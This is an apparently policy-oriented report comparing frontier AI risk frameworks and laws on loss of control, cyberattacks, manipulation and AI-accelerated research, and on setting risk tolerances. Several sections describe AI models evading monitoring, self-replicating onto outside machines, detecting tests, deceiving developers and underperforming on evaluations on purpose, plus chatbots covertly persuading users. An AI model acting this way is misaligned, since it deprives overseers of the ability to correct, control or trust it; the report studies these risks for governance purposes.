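Under the EU Code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Other lists use similar headings for different things. The Frontier Model Forum includes systems that pursue objectives nobody programmed and systems that improve themselves so quickly that governance can't keep up. Raman and colleagues' "model autonomy" category includes models that could help develop lethal autonomous weapons, although an army might have full control of such a weapon.

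On its web page for the Chinese framework, AI45Lab distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually reduce their oversight. As an example of the passive kind, a bank might let AI agents approve each other's software changes until no employee understood the system well enough to take over. The EU definition could cover both kinds, but California and New York refer to a model "evading" control, which fits only the active kind.

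An active loss of control might begin when training gives a model a tendency its developer didn't intend. The model behaves well during testing, perhaps because it can detect that it is being tested, so the developer deploys it with access to tools and computers. It might then avoid monitoring, or copy itself onto machines the developer doesn't control, in which case switching off the original would no longer be enough to stop it.

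Loss of control differs from the other two categories because it doesn't require an attacker. It is severe partly because the usual remedy for a faulty product, withdrawing or repairing it, depends on somebody still controlling the product. The eventual harm is also much harder to bound than that of a cyberattack, because it depends on what the model can do and what it has access to.

Shanghai AI Lab tested several steps on this path. In the self-replication test, an agent had to set up a working copy of itself, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the software needed to run them, on other machines without human supervision. Most models stayed in the green zone, but several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached the yellow zone. The lab found the same pattern when it tested for strategic deception and scheming by checking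 whether models lied under pressure or deliberately did badly in evaluations. No model reached the yellow zone for uncontrolled AI research.

Liu and colleagues covered all three areas again in February 2026. Official concern has also grown. AI Safety in China reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

Raman and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived people strategically and kept doing so through safety training. They also explain that deception can hide risks in the other categories. A model might recognise a test of its weapons knowledge and underperform on purpose. The developer, thinking it harmless, might then release it widely, and it could help a terrorist. If models can do this, a low score on a biology test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

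Experiments like these show that some models can take individual steps towards escaping control. They provide much less evidence about how often a model would take those steps in ordinary use, or whether it could complete the whole sequence while a developer was trying to stop it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that, unlike CBRN and cyber threats, autonomous behaviour risks have no historical precedent and no established assessment methods.

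The new state laws should produce better evidence. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents even if nobody was hurt. For example, they must report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. California's emergency services office must produce anonymised summaries of incidents each year from January 2027, and New York's new AI office must do the same from January 2028.

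### What earns a risk its place

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) has the most detailed criteria for deciding whether a risk is systemic. Besides addressing the four risks it specifies, signatories must list other risks that their model might pose, analyse the nature and sources of each, and decide which are systemic. A company uses the criteria to find additional risks and can't use them to argue that one of the four doesn't belong. The criteria also help explain why the drafters chose those four.

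The criteria include three essential characteristics:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model and their customers.

The Code also lists six contributing characteristics. A risk may grow with a model's capabilities or with the number of people it reaches. It may materialise faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, or be difficult or impossible to reverse. A few actors or events may also be able to cause disproportionate harm. The Code doesn't specify how many of the six a risk must have.

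Cyber offence is a good test of these criteria because it doesn't easily meet all of them. The hardest one to meet is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A convincing scam email doesn't qualify, since models far behind the frontier can write one. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and turning it into a working attack is a better candidate. The words "large-scale sophisticated" in the EU definition keep the category focused on attacks for which an advanced model makes a difference.

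But an ability that only the best models have this year may be available in cheap ones next year. The risk would then fail this criterion because it was no longer specific to the frontier, even though many more people could cause it. In their statement on the European Commission's final text, the Code's chairs assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and urged the Commission to raise or replace the computing threshold before it captured hundreds of models. Changing the threshold would keep the rules proportionate, but it could also release a developer from these duties while its model's hacking abilities were still dangerous.

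The other two essential characteristics are easier to satisfy. An attack that stopped hospitals or payment systems in several member states would have a significant impact on the EU market. The risk could also spread through the value chain, because thousands of products may run on the same model. Someone who finds a way around the model's safeguards in one product can often try the same method in others.

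Cyber offence also has most of the contributing characteristics. More capable models can find more difficult flaws, and a model with more users is likely to have more malicious ones. Automated attacks can outpace the people repairing the software. A small group may be able to cause a power cut, which can stop water pumps and mobile networks. The harm is only partly reversible, since an organisation can restore its systems from backups but can't make stolen medical records secret again. The release of a contagious pathogen would be much more clearly irreversible.

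The Frontier Model Forum has a shorter set of criteria. The risk should be greater than it would be with existing tools such as search engines, its effects should be severe and large-scale, and there should be a credible path to extreme harm that could be immediate or irreversible. The Forum accepts that a sufficiently catastrophic risk can belong in a framework even if it is unlikely. The case for including loss of control depends heavily on this, because nobody can calculate its probability from past cases, although its path to harm is plausible and parts of it have experimental support.

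Speed and irreversibility matter more in the Forum's criteria than in the EU's, where they only add to the case for including a risk. This makes it harder for slow, cumulative harms to qualify, and may help explain why the EU includes harmful manipulation and the Forum does not. The Forum's members would bear much of the burden of a longer list, so they have an interest in strict criteria, but they say developers manage many other risks through separate policies.

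### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and the kinds of model behaviour that could lead to it, not by whether the risk is fast, irreversible or specific to frontier models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident involving one of the behaviours in the table.

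These numbers are low compared with other definitions of catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars. It also notes that the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. The New York State Senate's earlier version of the RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, but New York adopted California's lower figure in the final version.

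Numerical limits give developers and regulators a definite standard, but they leave gaps. If criminals used autonomous agents to carry out 10,000 separate ransomware attacks costing $200,000 each, the damage would total $2 billion. The law might not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because no single incident came close to $1 billion. A court could perhaps treat the whole campaign as one incident, but neither definition settles the question. New York's law does specify that a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

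The laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Only developers with annual revenues above $500 million, including those of their affiliates, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe their thresholds for judging when a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, but they choose those thresholds themselves. Neither state sets a maximum probability, so two companies could agree that an attack killing 51 people would be catastrophic and still accept very different chances of it happening.

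## Which risks do some lists include and others leave out?

Harmful manipulation, discrimination, toxic content, economic disruption and AI-accelerated AI research each appear on some lists of severe risks but not others. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the purpose of such a list.

A company's position can also depend on which of its documents you read. Google has a single policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, but OpenAI has two, which differ on manipulation and on AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company itself defines the most serious risks, while its Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. When OpenAI published the second document, it called the first the foundation of its approach.

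| Document | Harmful manipulation | Discrimination, toxic content, economic disruption | AI-accelerated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Samwald and colleagues | Always assessed | Assessed if the developer finds a systemic risk | Part of loss of control |
| Google, April 2026 | One exploratory capability level | No entry | Two capability levels of its own |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not tracked | Not tracked | Tracked as AI self-improvement |
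| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Listed, but with no tiers | No entry | Part of loss of control |
| Raman and colleagues | Listed | Listed | No separate entry |

### Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation means using AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI used to track a similar risk, persuasion. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, a model would reach the "critical" level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

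OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion as a category. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit. The last criterion looks like the hardest for persuasion to meet, since propaganda usually works slowly and people can change their minds again. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company handles persuasion in other ways, including rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

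Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole divided safety experts, and that several praised its clearer risk categories. The blogger thezvi found the reasoning on persuasion unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that society has to provide much of the response to persuasive AI, but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part, and cites the old critical threshold. A model that could talk almost anyone into anything would clearly be a severe risk, so the dispute is largely about whether persuasion can become that powerful, which researchers have started to test.

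### What the persuasion experiments found

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people rated their agreement with statements about UK politics before and after talking to a model that tried to change their minds. A conversation with GPT-4o moved their opinions 2.94 percentage points more than a written message from the same model, or 41% more. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. By these figures, a conversation moved opinion by about ten points in total. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

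Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether people would also act. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions about issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. In the first experiment, people whom a model tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who chatted with a model about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

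Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signatures (0.05). In the second experiment, telling the model to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Opinions shifted mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

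A model reaches Google's manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm. A developer that measured only opinions, as most persuasion research has, could easily misjudge which of its models was closest to the threshold.

In all these experiments, people had agreed to talk to a chatbot about a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with common features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view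 of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it fit naturally into the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. The open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, while stealth persuasion moved it by one point, too little to distinguish from zero.

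The main obstacle was getting participants to discuss basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested economic topics to the chatbot for everyone, but 40% of the stealth group still never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had chosen it partly because it comes up easily. Their method could work when people did discuss the topic. In a separate test, they paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions, and attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations.

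Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. That seems right for a chatbot that waits for users to raise a subject, but an influence operation can contact voters through fake accounts and start the conversation itself. The experiment also can't show much about manipulation of powerful decision-makers, where changing a few minds might be enough.

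### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

If exposure is the main limit on AI persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues also suspect, testing a model's persuasive ability measures only part of the risk. This supports the position OpenAI took in May 2026. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation, as the EU Code requires, but describes the company's approach as exploratory and sets no tiers. OpenAI argues that many of these risks, such as influence operations, are better addressed by monitoring how people use a model after release than by testing the model beforehand. A propagandist's individual requests may look like ordinary copywriting, and the campaign may be visible only across many accounts.

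At a meeting of the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office discussed how similar evidence, drawn from models' real-world use, could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The discussion covered systemic risks in general, but such evidence may help most with manipulation.

But a developer can't monitor how people use a model once they have downloaded its weights. Monitoring is also a poor safeguard when the company itself is doing the manipulating, because the company that runs a chatbot can change its instructions and would also do the monitoring. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

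Google sets a capability level for manipulation, but calls it exploratory and recommends less security for models that reach it than for models that speed up AI research. It reasons that manipulation would cause harm relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. The published level still gives outsiders something to check. OpenAI's example suggests that a company may add a category to its policy because a mandatory list includes it, yet set no limit on the risk.

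### Discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption

Raman and colleagues added these categories after concluding, from a workshop and the second draft of the EU Code, that the most probable harms would build up gradually as organisations adopted AI in critical areas. For example, workplace automation and large-scale discrimination could cause widespread economic losses and worsen existing inequalities.

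In their view, concentrating on advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities draws effort away from the hazards of current models, including what those models do badly. It also makes it easier for the industry to avoid responsibility for gradual social damage. A biased model doesn't need to be especially capable to cause an employer to reject qualified applicants. If more capable models were less biased, a capability threshold could even single out the less biased ones.

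But a tolerance designed for single events doesn't suit harms like these well. California and New York count only harm from a single incident, and OpenAI counts only harm that is immediate or irreversible. Suppose a million people lose their jobs over five years. Their employers may have used several companies' models, and some would have cut the jobs anyway. No developer could say how much of the loss its model had caused, let alone forecast it before release.

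Choosing a baseline is also difficult. An AI expert on the panel for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gave an example from medicine. Doctors use a statistical formula to estimate patients' kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function for certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The expert asked whether those deaths should count in full, or only in comparison with the most likely alternative, an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover.

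These difficulties don't apply equally to all the added categories. A tolerance can be a rate, like aviation's limit on failures per flight-hour, and researchers can measure discrimination by how much more often a model wrongly rejects applicants from one group than from another. The developer of a general-purpose model can do some of this testing, but it doesn't know every decision its customers will use the model for, and the employer or bank usually knows more. Economic disruption is much harder to set a tolerance for, because no test of a single model would measure it.

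Raman and colleagues' category of toxic content includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. A red line makes more sense than a tolerance for these, because few people would want a company to publish an acceptable number of such images. For other toxic content, the experts disagreed about how severe the risk was and who was to blame. One wrote that exposure had already led to deaths, another that most of the material comes from users deliberately provoking the model, and a third that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years.

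The EU's Code takes a middle course. None of these harms is among its four specified risks, but it also requires developers to look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, as CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, notes. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), this wider search also covers risks to public health and to the well-being of society, such as damage to democratic processes. So a signatory can't ignore large-scale discrimination, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it. This leaves a lot to the developer's judgement, but it avoids requiring a number that nobody knows how to calculate.

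Even the broader Berkeley list, by Raman and colleagues, leaves out environmental damage, though they accept that AI might lead companies to put short-term profit ahead of sustainability. Once a list includes slow and diffuse harms, it is hard to find a principled place to end it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI models that speed up AI research are a concern because of what might follow, rather than because the speedup does direct harm. It is therefore unclear whether AI-accelerated research should be a separate category or one of the routes to another risk.

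The EU Code treats a model's ability to help build its successors as a route to loss of control. This is reasonable because a list of harms is easier to use if every entry is a harm, and this ability seems most dangerous if people lose control of the resulting models. Counting the same danger twice would also make risks harder to add up.

Google treats the acceleration of AI research as a separate risk because it could increase several other risks at once. A thief who stole a model that can speed up this research could use it to build more powerful models, including ones that help with weapons, even if no one lost control of an AI system. Rapid progress would also leave society less time to adapt. Google therefore recommends stronger security for these models than for any others in its framework. A model reaches the lower threshold if it has substantially accelerated AI progress compared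 with historical rates, and the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

For most dangerous abilities, a company has to worry that outsiders will get more out of its model than its own testers did. But Google doesn't expect any outside group to try harder than it does to speed up AI research, so it can also use its own rate of progress as evidence.

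Treating AI self-improvement as part of loss of control can leave out the risk of faster AI research, as OpenAI's two documents show. The Preparedness Framework tracks self-improvement as its own category. The Frontier Governance Framework puts it under loss of control, where the three tiers describe how well a model carries out complex projects and evades detection but don't mention the speed of AI research. A model that doubled the pace of research while behaving honestly wouldn't clearly fit any tier. The document also covers internal use of models only in some cases, involving risks from a model getting round oversight, although a company could speed up its research with a model it never released.

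This became more than a question of classification in November 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers accelerate too.

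Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic's threshold covers both observed and expected speed-ups, whereas an expectation wouldn't be enough to cross Google's lower threshold. Two companies in the same position could therefore reach different conclusions about whether they had crossed their thresholds. A shared category wouldn't remove that difference, but would make it easier to see.

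### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Most lists come from small groups of drafters. Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts from 37 countries rank 24 types of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. The experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included academics, risk managers, and staff of the UK and Korean AI safety institutes.

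Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments carry on as they are:

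| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Closest entry on the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | Most of them, including weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | None |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | Socioeconomic disruption, in Raman and colleagues |
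| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Harmful manipulation, though this risk is unintentional |

The ranking solidly supports including weapons and cyberattacks, which were also the most common answer when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most (26.8%). Support for including manipulation is also fairly strong. Deliberate disinformation and influence came third on that question, with 22.1%, and persuasion is part of the "dangerous capabilities" category. That category also includes AI development, although the experts didn't rate it separately. AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the risk closest to loss of control, ranked outside the top five for severity, but the estimated chance of catastrophe was still about 17%.

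Power centralisation and competition between developers ranked above many risks that companies already cover, yet neither has its own entry on any of the lists compared here. The omission is defensible because a developer can't set a tolerance for competition in which it is only one participant, whereas it can decide not to release a model that helps with nerve agents. Saeri and colleagues suggest competition policy and labour protections for structural problems like these, because safeguards on individual models won't solve them.

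The panel's estimates give some support to a broader list. Even if companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 11% for inequality and unemployment and 12% for environmental harm. All 24 risks stayed above 5%. These figures are less striking given that a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output and didn't have to come from one event. A slow economic harm can meet that definition fairly easily but usually can't meet California's, so the experts and the legislators were partly considering different kinds of harm.

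The order of the top five also means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had put themselves forward. Such specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The panel is also not wholly independent of the lists, since many of the study's authors were panellists, and four of the five Berkeley researchers who wrote the broadest list were among the study's authors.

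The expert panel rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly all 24 risks, including many that the developers' safety frameworks leave out. It gave similar ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

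## What does a usable tolerance for each category look like?

A tolerance is the amount of a risk that a developer will accept. To be usable, it must specify a severity of harm and a probability, and link both to something the developer can measure before releasing a model. Campos and colleagues describe a step-by-step method for making that link.

### From a tolerance to a test result

If a developer can put a number on the harm, it states its tolerance as a severity and a probability over a period of time, such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. If it can't, it describes a harmful scenario in words and puts a number only on the probability.

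Next, the developer models how the harm would come about by breaking each route into steps, such as a criminal group finding a flaw in a bank's software. Experts then estimate how much an AI model would help with each step. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a group's chance of getting malware into a large listed company by ten percentage points. A set of tasks chosen this way can serve as a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of how large the risk is. It is more informative than an ordinary benchmark because experts have already tied the score to a real-world consequence.

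For each threshold on the risk indicator, the developer works out how much protection it would need if a model reached that threshold. It measures this protection with a key control indicator, a sign of how well safeguards work. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises, the developer needs "security level 3" (a grade of protection against theft of the model's weights) to keep the risk within the $500 million tolerance. They admit that links like this one are still hard to establish with current methods.

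Besides controlling for theft, a developer might count how many conversations a month get round its safeguards against misuse. For models so capable that tests can no longer show they are harmless, Campos and colleagues want positive evidence that the model won't cause harm, perhaps from researchers reverse-engineering its internal workings. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a way to get strong evidence of this kind for large language models.

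A developer that can't reach the required level of control must halt development as well as release until it can, because somebody could steal an unreleased model, and a loss of control could begin during training. To avoid a sudden stop, the developer can forecast which thresholds a model will cross by using scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it.

### Why any two settle the third

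In the simplest case, the relationship between the three quantities is one line of arithmetic:

*remaining risk = risk the model adds without safeguards × (1 − share of it that safeguards remove)*

The risk that remains after safeguards must not exceed the tolerance. In an example with invented figures, 200 criminal groups each attempt one major cyberattack a year, and 0.5% of the attempts succeed without the model, or one expected success a year. With the model's help and no safeguards, the success rate rises to 0.8%, or 1.6 expected successes a year, so the model adds 0.6. If the tolerance is 0.1 added successes a year, or about one extra successful attack per decade, safeguards must remove at least 0.5 of the 0.6, or about 83% of the increase.

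The developer could also start from its safeguards. If the best ones available remove only half of the increase, a model can add at most 0.2 successes a year before safeguards without exceeding the tolerance. That corresponds to a success rate of 0.6%, so the developer would need to find the test score that matches this rate and keep its models below that score. If it released the original model with the weaker safeguards, it would accept 0.3 added successes a year, three times its stated tolerance.

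Campos and colleagues think developers will often have to start from the safeguards they have, because few exist against the most severe risks. The model's capability is then the main thing a developer can vary.

Blocking 83% of harmful requests doesn't necessarily remove 83% of the added risk, because an attacker can rephrase a refused question, and help with one difficult step may matter more than help with ten easy ones. The developer therefore also needs to estimate how much of the risk its measured block rate removes.

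The baseline also has to stay fixed. If developers measured each new release only against the previous one, ten releases that each added the full 0.1 would double the number of successful attacks.

### Changing one input

Of all the inputs, the success rate with the model's help is probably the hardest to know before release. The answer depends heavily on it:

| Success rate with the model | Added successes a year | Share safeguards must remove |
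|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | 0.1 | None |
| 0.6% | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.8% | 0.6 | 83% |
| 1.0% | 1.0 | 90% |
| 2.0% | 3.0 | 97% |

If the estimated chance of a successful attack rises by a quarter of a percentage point, a model can go from needing no safeguards to needing safeguards that remove 83% of its added risk. Experts' estimates could easily differ by that much. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one expert gives each step a 35% chance of working once the previous one has, while another gives it 38%. The first expert would estimate that the whole attack succeeds about 0.5% of the time and the second about 0.8%, so they would disagree about whether the model needs safeguards.

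In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried the full calculation on nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing emails to espionage by highly capable groups. They followed the procedure in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They made these estimates first for a world with little or no AI, and then for attackers using models that could complete progressively harder hacking tasks.

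Nine cybersecurity experts provided estimates for one of the nine, a type of ransomware attack on smaller companies. The researchers also had language models act as experts, partly to see whether the method could be made cheaper. The language models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compounded in the calculation, so the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language models'.

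In the illustrative example, a tenfold disagreement would determine whether safeguards are required at all. Someone who thought the model added 0.6 successes a year would require safeguards that removed 83% of the increase, while someone who thought it added 0.06 would require none. The human experts weren't always consistent either. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the one for attacks without it, apparently by overlooking the baseline.

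The trial also suggests that the example is too simple. The example keeps the number of groups at 200, but Murray and colleagues found that AI increased risk through all four factors, including the number of attackers. If the model's help persuaded another 50 groups to try, the model would add 1.0 successes a year instead of 0.6, and safeguards would have to prevent 90% of them.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They published the figures so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements, which isn't possible with ratings such as "high" or "medium". That seems the right way to treat these calculations for now, because a developer learns which assumptions matter most even if it can't trust the final number.

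It can also choose safeguards that would be adequate under many different assumptions, which here means most rows of the table and not just the middle one. Planners for climate change and disasters take this approach with a technique called robust decision-making, in which they test each option against many plausible futures instead of relying on a single forecast. Ziosi and colleagues, who describe the technique, caution that such methods remain largely untested for frontier AI.

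### Deaths, dollars and scenarios

Campos and colleagues suggest measuring biological risks in casualties and cyber risks in economic damage. The table below extends their approach to the EU Code's other specified risks. The cyber tolerance is a fictional example of theirs, and the other figures are also illustrative.

| Category | Example of a tolerance | Possible risk indicator | Possible control indicator |
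|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people | Score on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Share of dangerous biology questions the model answers |
| Cyberattacks | Less than a 1% chance a year of $500 million in damage | Score on hacking exercises | Protection of the weights against theft |
| Loss of control | Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a model keeps running on outside computers after its developer tries to shut it down | Success at copying itself in tests | Share of staged escape attempts that monitoring catches |
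| Harmful manipulation | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that a covert AI campaign changes the result of a national election | Effect on votes or signatures in experiments | Share of staged campaigns that monitoring catches |

Deaths are the natural unit for biological weapons. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis in nuclear engineering, to distinguish individual risk, which is one person's chance of dying in a given year, from societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people. Societal risk suits biological weapons better, because a limit on average deaths per year would depend almost entirely on a guess about the worst possible pathogen. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of ten million deaths averages out at 10,000 deaths a year, which would outweigh every other scenario in the calculation. A limit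 on the chance of exceeding a given death toll is less sensitive to that guess.

Anterola and colleagues found that the evidence on biological attacks is too thin to support any figure. A tolerance in this category therefore mostly serves as a standard for arguing about the evidence, whichever unit the developer chooses. The developer can still measure the indicators precisely.

Money is a reasonable unit for a cyberattack tolerance because attacks are frequent and victims and insurers put a price on the damage. A limit on total damage per year would also cover the thousands of smaller attacks that California's single-incident definition might miss. But money is a poor measure of the harm when an attack shuts down a hospital, so a developer might want a second limit for deaths.

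For loss of control, almost any figure for the harm would be a guess. The scenario has to be specific enough for people to agree on whether it has happened. "Humans lose control of AI" is too vague, but people could check whether a model was still running on somebody else's computers. The cyber calculation is also hard to reuse here because the model itself would be the attacker. The number of attempts would depend on how often it tried to escape, which could change with its training or task. The scenario also has to cover models the company uses only internally.

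A tolerance for manipulation is even harder to set, because it may be impossible to establish, even after an election, that a campaign changed the result. If AI persuasion is limited mainly by how many people it reaches, an indicator measured after release, such as the number of people a network of fake accounts has reached, might be more useful than any test score.

Campos and colleagues describe a tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide between abilities. A company that specialised in coding might allocate more of it to cyber risk. Dividing the budget works only if the risks are measured in the same unit, and deaths and economic damage are not.

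### One failure per billion flight-hours

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is the usual model for an AI tolerance. Campos and colleagues calculate that this equals one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to reach a billion hours, so a manufacturer can't show that it meets the limit by counting crashes alone. Engineers instead map the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each one is.

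That calculation works because engineers can test parts separately and metal fatigue doesn't change in response to inspections. A language model has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates, and attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

Aviation also has an obvious unit of exposure, the flight-hour. Medical regulators can count patients. Raman and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration considers the number of patients exposed to a device, the chance that it malfunctions, and the chance that the malfunction harms a patient. For AI, the equivalent unit might be a conversation, but a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow a catastrophe every day for a service that handled a billion conversations a day. A limit per calendar year avoids this problem because it doesn't become looser as more people use the model.

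The Federal Aviation Administration, not aircraft manufacturers, sets the aviation figure. Until regulators set tolerances for AI, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. The illustrative tolerance of one extra successful cyberattack per decade would need substantial justification.

### What Measure 4.1 of the EU Code requires

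The EU Code doesn't require a tolerance in this form. Measure 4.1, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, requires a signatory to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it identifies, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The signatory must define the tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, and may also include the model's behavioural tendencies or estimates of risk.

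Without this last condition, a developer whose model had reached the top tier could keep making it more capable without crossing another threshold. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, which gives the EU's AI Office some warning.

A signatory may use other criteria for a risk that tiers don't suit, such as large-scale discrimination, but not for the four specified risks. Manipulation is one of the four, so OpenAI's decision to set no tiers for it is hard to reconcile with the Code, even if the company's preference for monitoring is reasonable.

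Signatories must separately estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but the Code accepts ratings such as "moderate" or "unlikely" instead of numbers. A company could therefore comply without stating a probability that it would refuse to accept. It must still justify how its tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable, and it probably couldn't do that convincingly without having something like a tolerance in mind.

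When it applies its tiers, the signatory must include a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers failed to bring out everything the model could do.
- The safeguards may work less well than expected, because people get round them or switch them off.

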